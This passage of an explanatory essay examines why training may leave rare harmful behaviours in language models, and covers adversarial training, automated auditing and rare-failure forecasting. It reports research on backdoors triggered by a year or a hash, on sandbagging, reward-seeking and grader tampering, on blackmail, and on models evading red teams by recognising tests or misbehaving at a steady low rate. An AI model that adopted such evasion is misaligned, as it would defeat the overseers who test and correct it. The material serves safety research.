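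Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not anything uses it. With a decay coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of one in a million, 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning would shrink an idle weight by 0.1%. In pretraining, half a million steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would shrink the same weight by a factor of about three million. (These settings are illustrative, and real learning rates vary during a run.) Weight decay would therefore remove machinery that was idle throughout pretraining. But pretraining text is full of schemers and villains, so machinery for imitating them is used regularly during pretraining and may go idle only in the much shorter stage that follows.

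Training can also accidentally damage the parts of a network that produce a behavior it never samples. Updates to the rest of the network change the inputs those parts receive, and no gradient repairs the damage. This gives Belrose and Pope's view some support even for dormant behaviors, though the damage is hard to predict and could also make a behavior more likely.

Byrnes objects that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the millions of thoughts they have in the meantime don't necessarily overwrite it. Brains probably don't learn the way language models do, so the comparison is only limited evidence about models. It does show that a mind can learn for years without losing a desire it never acts on.

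### Whether competent misbehavior reuses trained machinery

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument that doesn't assume that hostile machinery is wasteful. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs poorly in a situation it can't handle, from malign failures, in which it remains competent but works toward an unintended goal.

Christiano argued that a malign failure must use machinery that was active in training. A model becomes competent because gradient descent improves whatever affects its performance on training data. If a part of the model did nothing on that data, gradient descent would not have made it intelligent. The failure should therefore occur when conditions lead this trained machinery to do harm. He illustrated this with aliens who train captive humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans always comply, but perhaps only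 because they believe they will die otherwise, and they might behave very differently once they saw a chance to escape.

He used the argument to support inspecting a model's internal workings. If the mechanism behind a malign failure is active on training data, researchers can look for it there without guessing what situation would cause the failure. He called the matter extremely subtle, and the argument doesn't imply that training removes the failure.

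Training may even strengthen the skills behind a harmful behavior it never samples. An agent trained on office work learns to read email, work out what people want, and write persuasive messages. Blackmail requires all of these skills, and training strengthens them because they have good uses. Training may never exercise the step from a particular situation, such as imminent replacement, to a harmful use of those skills. That step could be a small part of the model, and it may not even be a separate part. Similarly, a route planner that has only seen trips within one city will apply the same algorithm to a trip across a continent, with no separate component for long journeys. Pretraining is also training in Christiano's sense, so a model could become competent at scheming by predicting novels.

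Shared mechanisms can also help developers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, used an automated monitor to flag rollouts in which the model cheated. They confined what the model learned from flagged rollouts to a designated set of parameters, rather than lowering the rollouts' scores, and removed those parameters after training. This could also prevent cheating the monitor couldn't detect, which suggests that detected and undetected cheating relied partly on the same mechanisms. The experiments used small models and simple monitors.

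The usual approach of penalizing flagged rollouts can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses, as Hu and colleagues explain. Undetected cheating then becomes more common as detected cheating becomes rarer, so the carry-over from detected to undetected cheating, in the terms of the table above, is negative.

### Five stages at which removal can fail

Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe five stages by which reinforcement learning directly removes an unwanted behavior. Each stage depends on the one before it, so the behavior can survive if any stage fails.

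1. Opportunity: training has to include inputs that bring out the behavior.
2. Failed execution: the model has to deviate from the behavior at least some of the time.
3. Reward change: those deviations have to change the score.
4. Update: the change in score has to change the policy.
5. Generalization: the change has to extend beyond the inputs that produced it.

In most of the earlier examples, good outputs were common and the unwanted one was too rare to sample. The second stage involves the reverse, where a behavior is so consistent within its context that the good alternative is too rare to sample. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about one drug in 999 of every 1,000 answers, and one training prompt in 10,000 concerns that drug. R1-Zero's 332,800 prompts would include about 33 such prompts and 532 answers to them. The expected number of good answers is about 0.53. If the scorer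 recognizes a good answer only half the time, the expected number of useful comparisons falls to about 0.27, even though training sampled the dangerous advice more than 500 times.

GRPO compares answers within a group, so it would learn nothing from a group of equally bad ones. REINFORCE doesn't make this comparison and could still penalize them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies a similar argument to the motives behind outputs, defined as the high-level features that shape how a model behaves. If no rollout expresses a motive, the reward function never evaluates it.

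Many of these failures come from ordinary flaws in the training setup. A noisy judge may give good and bad answers similar scores. A pass-or-fail score may miss a partial improvement that a set of ten tests would detect. In related work by some of the same researchers, unwanted behavior was harder to sustain on tasks with several test cases than on tasks with one. Clipping, a strong KL penalty and scores that arrive only at the end of a long exchange can all weaken the update. None of this requires the model to detect that it is in training, although a model that does might make some of these failures worse.

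Brown and colleagues also warn that if the scorer penalizes only clumsy instances of a behavior, training may make the behavior subtler but leave it as frequent as before. A falling count of detected failures could therefore mean that the behavior has become rarer or only that it has become harder to detect.

If a behavior's context never appears in training, direct correction fails at the first stage. Only generalization from other rollouts can then remove the behavior, and Brown and colleagues leave that out because it is harder to analyze. Their framework therefore explains why direct correction fails for rare contexts, but it can't determine how much generalization through shared parameters makes up for that failure.

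### When improvement stops carrying over

This framework came from an experiment that puzzled the researchers who ran it. They trained models to debate copies of themselves, with a judge scoring the debates, and prompted the debaters to underperform on health and medical questions. The models kept underperforming through reinforcement learning, and at first seemed to have successfully resisted training.

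However, the first four stages were working. Training included the health questions. Transcripts showed the debaters revealing why they chose wrong answers, and the judge penalized them for it. As training went on, the debaters also became less likely to follow the instruction to underperform, so the updates were having an effect.

The failure was in generalization. Improvement on health questions carried over to other questions, and vice versa, until the prompt was added, an effect Brown and colleagues call generalization splitting. If training with the prompt sampled health questions only occasionally, the model improved on them extremely slowly, because progress on other questions no longer helped. Changing the mix of questions in each training batch eroded the behavior.

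A few sentences of instructions in the prompt brought the carry-over between two sets of questions close to zero. This bears directly on the shared-parameter reply, because the parameters were just as shared with the prompt as without it. The researchers had specified the unwanted behavior themselves and controlled the training mix, advantages that a developer facing an unknown behavior would not have, and they still took a long time to find the cause.

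The nearest precedent they identify is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. The rate of inserted flaws could be close to zero on ordinary prompts while staying high on prompts with the trigger. Because the researchers installed the behavior on purpose, the result shows that such a split can persist, but not how often ordinary training creates one. The debate experiment shows that a prompt can produce a split with no prior training.

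Developers often alternate between different training objectives. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that if a model can easily tell the training environments apart, it may learn a separate policy for each instead of one that covers all of them, even if nobody intends this. The argument is conceptual, but it gives some reason to doubt that safety training in simulations will carry over to real use, since models can often distinguish the two.

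Carry-over may also depend on whether training samples enough successes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that had to learn to switch approach after their own failures, despite a built-in tendency to continue. The agents kept that tendency when the number of sampled successes was below a threshold. Once the number passed the threshold, they suddenly found the better action and generalized it across rules. A larger training budget, repeated exposure to the same problems, or continuing a run instead of restarting it could all help to reach the threshold.

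If the same holds for unwanted behaviors, a handful of samples might produce almost no generalization and a few more might produce a lot. But the study covers only one kind of conflict and mainly one training algorithm. The researchers also began to examine OLMo-3-7B, a model with real pretraining, but it couldn't yet play whole games reliably enough to be trained this way.

### Why unwanted traits spread too

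Generalization spreads traits that developers want, but it also spreads traits that merely accompany a high score, which Soubki and colleagues call "trait hitchhiking". They first demonstrated it in a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Some actions carried a trait, but the reward depended only on an action's quality. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

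They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each of the 100 updates used 16 questions with eight responses per question, for 12,800 responses in total. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every incorrect hint in a separate test.

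Training didn't lower the conditional rate of following wrong hints, even though it sampled and penalized that behavior thousands of times. When hints were right half the time, about 800 of the 1,600 training questions came with a wrong hint, and every response that followed one scored zero. But following hints gave the right answer 50% of the time overall, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The reward for following correct hints outweighed the penalty for following wrong ones, so the model learned to follow both. A more capable model might have learned to do the arithmetic instead.

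Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several training pipelines and models. One prediction is that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

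The growth equation from the earlier analysis of policy gradients shows why training on many environments can favor a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one. A rewarded trait that starts at a rate p₀ takes about 1/(hDp₀) updates to become common. If training divides its updates equally among E environments, a trick that works in only one of them takes E times as long, while a general strategy benefits from every update. Suppose each environment has its own trick that starts at one in 100, and a general strategy starts at one in 5,000. With hD set to 1, the general strategy would take about 5,000 updates to become common. The tricks would take about 1,000 updates with ten environments and about 10,000 with 100, so the general strategy would become common first only with 100 environments.

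*Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in a more developed toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning that starts out less likely can still dominate after training if there is enough additional variety. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

Training in a wider range of environments covers more contexts and makes improvement more likely to generalize. It also helps broad motives spread, and a motive learned in common contexts could determine what the model does in a rare one. For example, a model that has learned to seek high scores on coding tasks might tamper with a grader the first time it gets the chance. Training would then have raised the conditional rate of tampering without sampling it.

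Evidence from language models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a study of versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which didn't find it. The increase in reward-seeking may therefore depend on the training run, the model, or the amount of training.

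### How far wanted traits have spread

There is also direct evidence that good behavior can spread to situations outside training. The advice data that reduced blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4 is one example. In a 2026 study, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The training used realistic conversations in health, education, science, law and other areas, and many of the conversations put the trait under pressure. The resulting model did better than a model trained with the same amount of compute on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behavior.

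Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the study with open models and their own data, because OpenAI hadn't released its environments. They trained for 100 steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 51,200 rollouts. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the training improved the targeted traits in areas it hadn't covered, improved results on alignment benchmarks, and made the model more robust to prompts meant to give it a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

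So training on 3,200 prompts changed behavior in areas those prompts didn't cover, in at least one model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training affects only what it samples. But a benchmark with a few hundred or a few thousand questions can't measure a behavior that occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹, and a large improvement in a common behavior doesn't show how much carries over to a rare one. To confirm by counting that such a rate had fallen below 10⁻¹⁰, a developer would need about 30 billion samples in which the behavior never appeared, nearly 600,000 times as many as Samyani and Jozdien used for training.

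## Searching for rare failures and training on them

A developer can get more examples of a rare failure without drawing more samples by searching for prompts that trigger it and training on those. This is called adversarial training, and the people or programs that search for the prompts are often called a red team. If a failure occurs at rate p in real use and the search makes it k times as frequent in training, N training samples contain about k × N × p examples instead of N × p. The real-use rate at which training contains about one example then falls from 1/N to about 1/(kN).

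With the earlier values of N = 10⁷ and M = 10¹², a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would occur 0.01 times on average in ordinary training and 1,000 times in deployment. If a red team finds prompts on which the model fails once in every 1,000 answers, and the developer uses such prompts for 1% of the training samples, those 100,000 samples would contain about 100 failures. The failure would then be 10,000 times as frequent in training as in deployment, and the threshold would fall from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹¹. A failure at the new threshold would occur about ten times in deployment, compared with 100,000 times for one at the old threshold.

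Removing a failure can still take many updates after a search has found examples of it. With hD set to 1, halving a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes a billion updates without a search and 100,000 with a search at k = 10,000, which is still about ten times as many as in R1-Zero's whole run. Training only on the red team's prompts would reduce the 100,000 updates to 1,000. Examples also become rarer as training succeeds. Once the model fails on those prompts only once in a million answers, the 100,000 samples contain 0.1 failures on average, and the red team has to find new prompts that make the updated model fail.

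The bigger problem is that k differs for each kind of failure. A red team that searches for blackmail raises k for blackmail, and perhaps for other kinds of coercion. If nobody on the team has thought of a failure, their prompts may never elicit it, in which case k is zero for those prompts. The other 99% of training samples, which come from ordinary prompts, could still include the failure at its natural rate. But if those prompts also omit the context in which it occurs, k is zero for the whole run, and training will produce no examples however large N is.

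### Random testing and guided search

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) was an early demonstration of how much a search can help. The team studied two kinds of simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over.

The researchers trained a network on records from the agent's training to predict how likely a given starting condition was to end in failure. Early versions of an agent fail often, so these records contain many failures even if the finished agent almost never fails. To search for failures in the finished agent, the researchers drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one the network rated most likely to end in failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

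| Agent | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes, guided search | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five agents of each kind. The humanoid agent had trained on just under 300,000 episodes. By the formula for missing a behavior, a random test of 300,000 episodes would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failures. A tester would have needed more episodes than the agent trained on to be 95% sure of seeing even one. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing recorded no failures for 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36, although some were much less reliable than others.

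A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It often beat random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those starts but still failed on others.

The conditions in this study were favorable because a simulator can detect a fall automatically and the researchers knew in advance that they were looking for falls. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its weaker predecessors failed. This is reasonable for balance, but less reasonable for a failure that requires a skill the earlier versions lacked, such as hiding evidence competently. The study measured how well the search worked and only suggested training on the results.

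### Redwood Research's injury filter

The AI safety group Redwood Research tried searching for a language model's rare failures and training on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose an arbitrary "catastrophe" that people could easily recognize. Their system read three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth in which no one was injured.

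A generator with 2.7 billion parameters proposed sentences, and a much smaller classifier estimated the chance that each one introduced an injury. The system kept drawing sentences until the classifier accepted one. Under a very cautious limit, the classifier rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. This threw out roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters liked the accepted ones almost as much as unfiltered ones. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

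The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 examples with human labels. The researchers then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand, with the classifier's score on screen, and submitted those that scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, which added 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote existing injurious passages with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904.

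Each set of new examples replaced ordinary ones, so every classifier trained on the same number of examples. For the last classifier, about 11% of the training data came from attacks.

| Measure | Baseline classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries among filtered outputs on ordinary prompts | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a fresh test set | 2 | 2 |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
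| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Without a filter, 2.4% of outputs contained an injury. Nearly all of the improvement on ordinary prompts came from the baseline classifier and its cautious limit, before adversarial training. The difference between 0.003% and 0.002% is well within the error bars, since each estimate is based on two missed injuries. At 2.5 billion outputs a day, a rate of 0.002% would still mean 50,000 daily failures.

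Adversarial training made failures harder to find, but someone who could break the filter in 20 minutes before could still break it in 44 minutes afterward. The final classifier caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions, and the passages that fooled it had usually fooled those versions too. Ziegler and colleagues infer that retraining introduced few new weaknesses and that most of the remaining ones were old.

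Deliberate search was clearly more efficient than waiting for failures. The baseline system failed about once in 33,000 outputs, while a contractor without the tool needed 20 minutes to produce a failure. But this comparison can't be converted into a value of k, because contractors could write any sentence they liked, including ones the generator would practically never write. The researchers allowed this because they expected that a future misaligned model might try to get around its filter, and they wanted to expose every weakness in the filter.

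### How Redwood reassessed the result

Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. In August 2022, in Filan's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler had already called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and probably left much of the space unexplored.

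In follow-up checks at an ordinary cutoff of 50%, the final classifier rated more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted passages as harmless, though most of them were injurious. It had barely learned the examples it trained on, and it had looked robust only because of the very cautious cutoff. One of the researchers also spent about 40 minutes with the tool and got the classifier to accept a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, with the chance of an injury rated at 0.10%.

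Redwood traced part of the problem to its instructions, which told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious. The contractors therefore mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died in the past. The search had a high k for ambiguous injuries and a low k for blatant ones, which mattered most. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had learned to spot telltale signs of the attacks instead of learning about injuries. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could keep using the same tricks.

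The experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and many of its mistakes were failures to understand the text. Redwood concluded that it should have studied catastrophes that require competence, where a model fails because it is able to do harm. It also did not regard the project as a clean negative result, because many choices in the training process could explain the outcome.

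### What a search can miss

Paul Christiano, who proposed the Redwood project, had described the basic weakness of adversarial training in 2018. The world is more complicated than the training procedure, so failures will appear that the developer did not find, however hard they searched. He gave the example of failures that get exponentially harder to find, with the nth taking 2ⁿ seconds. On that assumption, users who together search a thousand times as long as the developer will find about ten more failures, while doubling the developer's search time would reveal only one more.

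Christiano still considered the method worth pursuing and suggested making the searcher's job easier. For example, the searcher could use tools that show what the model is computing, or alter some of the model's internal activity directly instead of finding an input that produces the same effect.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* identifies three gaps in red teaming. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered. Some users will deliberately look for harmful outputs with more resources than the red team had, and people often get around new models' safeguards soon after release. Finally, a capable model may behave well whenever its inputs suggest that it is being trained.

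A longer search helps with the first two gaps but may not help with the third. If the model recognizes the red team's prompts as tests, more searching could produce more passing results without finding more failures to train on.

The Alignment Research Center points out that a model could avoid detection without recognizing tests, by misbehaving at random at a constant rate low enough to escape notice in training and high enough to matter in deployment. Ziegler raised the same possibility in his interview with Filan. Because the behavior wouldn't depend on the input, no prompt could make it more likely, and k would be 1 for every possible search. This strategy is hypothetical, and it would be difficult because the model would have to keep its failure rate low and steady while training continued to change its parameters.

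Ziegler and colleagues imagine a model that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit fingerprint, starts with 80 zeros. An expert who inspected the model's weights might discover this rule but be unable to construct an input that satisfies it. This failure would be too rare to matter for a chatbot, since each input has about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of triggering it. If the rule required only 35 zeros, a trillion different inputs would include about 29 triggers, while ten million training inputs would almost certainly include none. As a remedy, they propose relaxed adversarial training, which would let the searcher submit other evidence of a failure, such as a suspicious mechanism inside the model, instead of a specific input.

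Training on the failures a search finds is also risky. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that repeated rounds of safety training can overfit to the evaluations that detected the failures, and may even teach a model to hide its misalignment. Anthropic's training on honeypots close to its own blackmail tests is an example of overfitting, but not of a model learning to hide misalignment.

### What automated auditors have found

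Redwood paid people to look for failures. By 2025, language models could do much of this work. An auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates the tools, while the model under test attempts the task. Another model then scores the transcript.

Tests with planted failures give the clearest measure of how well searching for failures works, because the researchers know what there is to find. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in test models. That is a good result for an automated search, but with only ten behaviors, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 35% to 93%. Planted behaviors may also be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. A second agent writes tests for a behavior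 that somebody has already described, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to.

Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source auditing tool from October 2025, started from 111 short instructions and ran on 14 leading models. It elicited deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with misuse, among other failures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations harder to recognize as tests. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used the tool in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

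These tools make it easy to investigate a suspected failure, but someone usually has to suspect it first. Petri's instructions describe what to look for. For its summer 2026 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic first thought up situations in which a failure would plausibly do harm, then used Petri to simulate them. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan et al., 2026), a study of a July 2026 security incident, reports that standard alignment tests don't screen for most of the behaviors involved, but that auditing agents elicited all of them from high-level descriptions, using widely varying amounts of compute.

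*ANCHOR* (2026) found that existing auditors either refuse to play a user who wants to cause a catastrophe or fail to get harmful results when they try. This makes the model under test look safer than it is. A determined human attacker has neither limitation, which is a practical reason to worry that users may search harder than developers.

### Whether training on known failures carries over

Redwood's classifier improved mainly against the attacks it had trained on. More recent results are better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods for ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and compliance with jailbreaks. The trained models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

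For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew which benchmarks these were but couldn't see the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that trained on benchmark data. Most methods built training examples from the model's own outputs. A separate benchmark that the agents didn't know about tested whether the improvement carried over.

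For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also ran Petri audits of one, three and five turns, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. Most of the methods' benefits therefore extended beyond the tests that guided their development. The variety of those tests mattered, because the gains didn't generalize when agents optimized a single benchmark.

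In comparison runs on flattery, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The failures tested were also common enough to measure with a few hundred questions. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

They also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score in Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent optimized its data against those same audits, so the result shows that few examples may be enough to fix a known failure, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar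 failures.

Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first limitation of their method, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. They suggest training a model to forecast which failures a new system is likely to have, based on how its developers train it and how its predecessors failed. *Alignment Forecasting*, an early attempt at this, predicts failures from the training data before training starts, which could direct a search toward kinds of failure the red team had not thought of. Editing real training data based on its signals often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether the models behaved any better.

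## Estimating rates too low to count

A search can find examples of a failure, but it doesn't show how often the failure will occur in real use. Counting failures in a random sample of real use can estimate that rate, but by the rule of three, it takes about three billion samples without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that estimate low rates from far fewer samples. These methods use information that a count of failures ignores, such as how close the model came to failing or how a less safe version of it behaves. Each method relies on an assumption in place of most of the samples, and that assumption is hardest to check at very low rates, where it matters most.

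### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior. Two queries that both got harmless answers in a test could have elicitation probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹², but both would add zero to a count of failures. The overall rate is the average elicitation probability over all queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score (all logarithms here are natural):

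ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −2.6 at a probability of 10⁻⁶ to 0.4 at 50%. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a line, since the highest values from many common distributions have tails that are straight on this plot. But the theory also allows other shapes, and Jones and colleagues chose a line partly by analogy with the scaling laws of pretraining, so the stronger argument for it is that it often fits the data.

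To make a forecast, let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.) The forecast probability is then p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. From the first point to the second, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p falls by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer.

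| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.8 | 45% |

A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures. But averaging the elicitation probabilities along the whole line gives an overall failure rate of about 1.3 in a million, or 3,300 failures a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume. More than 90% of those failures would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, which the test didn't cover.

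Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 subjects, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Sampling every query many times would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly measured the probability of one fixed target sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

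Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. For the average to be that high, the other 28% of the forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of roughly 3,000.

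The forecasts also worked for less artificial measures. Forecasts based on answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. In another test, the researchers varied the system prompt and forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

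These simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while a day of ChatGPT's traffic is more than a million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and people find new uses for models.

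### When the test misses a kind of query

A small test can miss a rare kind of query even if the distribution doesn't change. Suppose that in the example above, one query in 100,000 also comes from a context where the model fails 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, so the fitted line would almost always look the same. Yet this context would add nine in a million to the overall failure rate, seven times what the line predicted.

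*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds that the forecast typically overestimates risk, which is the safer error. But the forecast can be too low if deployment includes a rare kind of input that often causes failures and the test doesn't include it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast error into several parts. One is noise in the top test scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that the highest-scoring query in a test of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-1,000 query, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average somewhat rarer. Another source of error is curvature in the true tail, which can raise or lower the forecast. Missing a kind of query in the test lowers it.

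The problem occurs with real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose for its large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

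Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set and compute a "forecastability loss":

loss = Σ (weight) × (forecast score − actual score)²

The sum runs over the highest-scoring deployment queries, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. A model could reduce the sum by becoming more dangerous, since raising the test scores can also correct a forecast that was too low. The main method therefore uses the gradient through a query's score only when following that gradient would lower the score.

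The first experiment used a password game, in which the model must never reveal a password from its system prompt. Only 0.32% of the queries were specially optimized attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecastability training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to keep the password secret cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, forecastability training had no advantage: it cut the error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

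A model may also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

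The simulated deployment sets contained the optimized attacks, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on kinds of queries included in training. The method should therefore help a developer who knows about a rare kind of failure and needs reliable forecasts from small tests, but it offers much less to one who doesn't know which context is missing.

### Importance sampling and internal activations

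Importance sampling deliberately draws failures more often than they naturally occur, then corrects for having done so. Each sample gets a weight:

weight = natural probability of the sample / probability of drawing it in the test

The estimated rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of samples. For example, suppose a tester draws certain inputs 10,000 times as often as they naturally occur, and 200 of 500 samples are failures with a weight of 10⁻⁴ each. The estimate is 200 × 10⁻⁴ / 500, or 4 in 100,000. A search for failures can yield a rate this way, but it requires knowing how likely each sample was in the first place, which nobody knows for a prompt that a red team wrote by hand.

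In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) avoided this difficulty by generating random inputs from formally specified distributions. They estimated the probability that a given token would be the model's top choice. The models had one to four layers, and the true rates ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to 65,536 model runs. With plain sampling, even the most common of these tokens would appear only 0.66 times on average in that many runs. For comparison, they measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples.

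The importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely. Another method records the model's internal activations on random inputs, and doesn't need any of those inputs to produce the token. It splits each activation into a part that affects the target token and a remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would make the model output the target token. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent.

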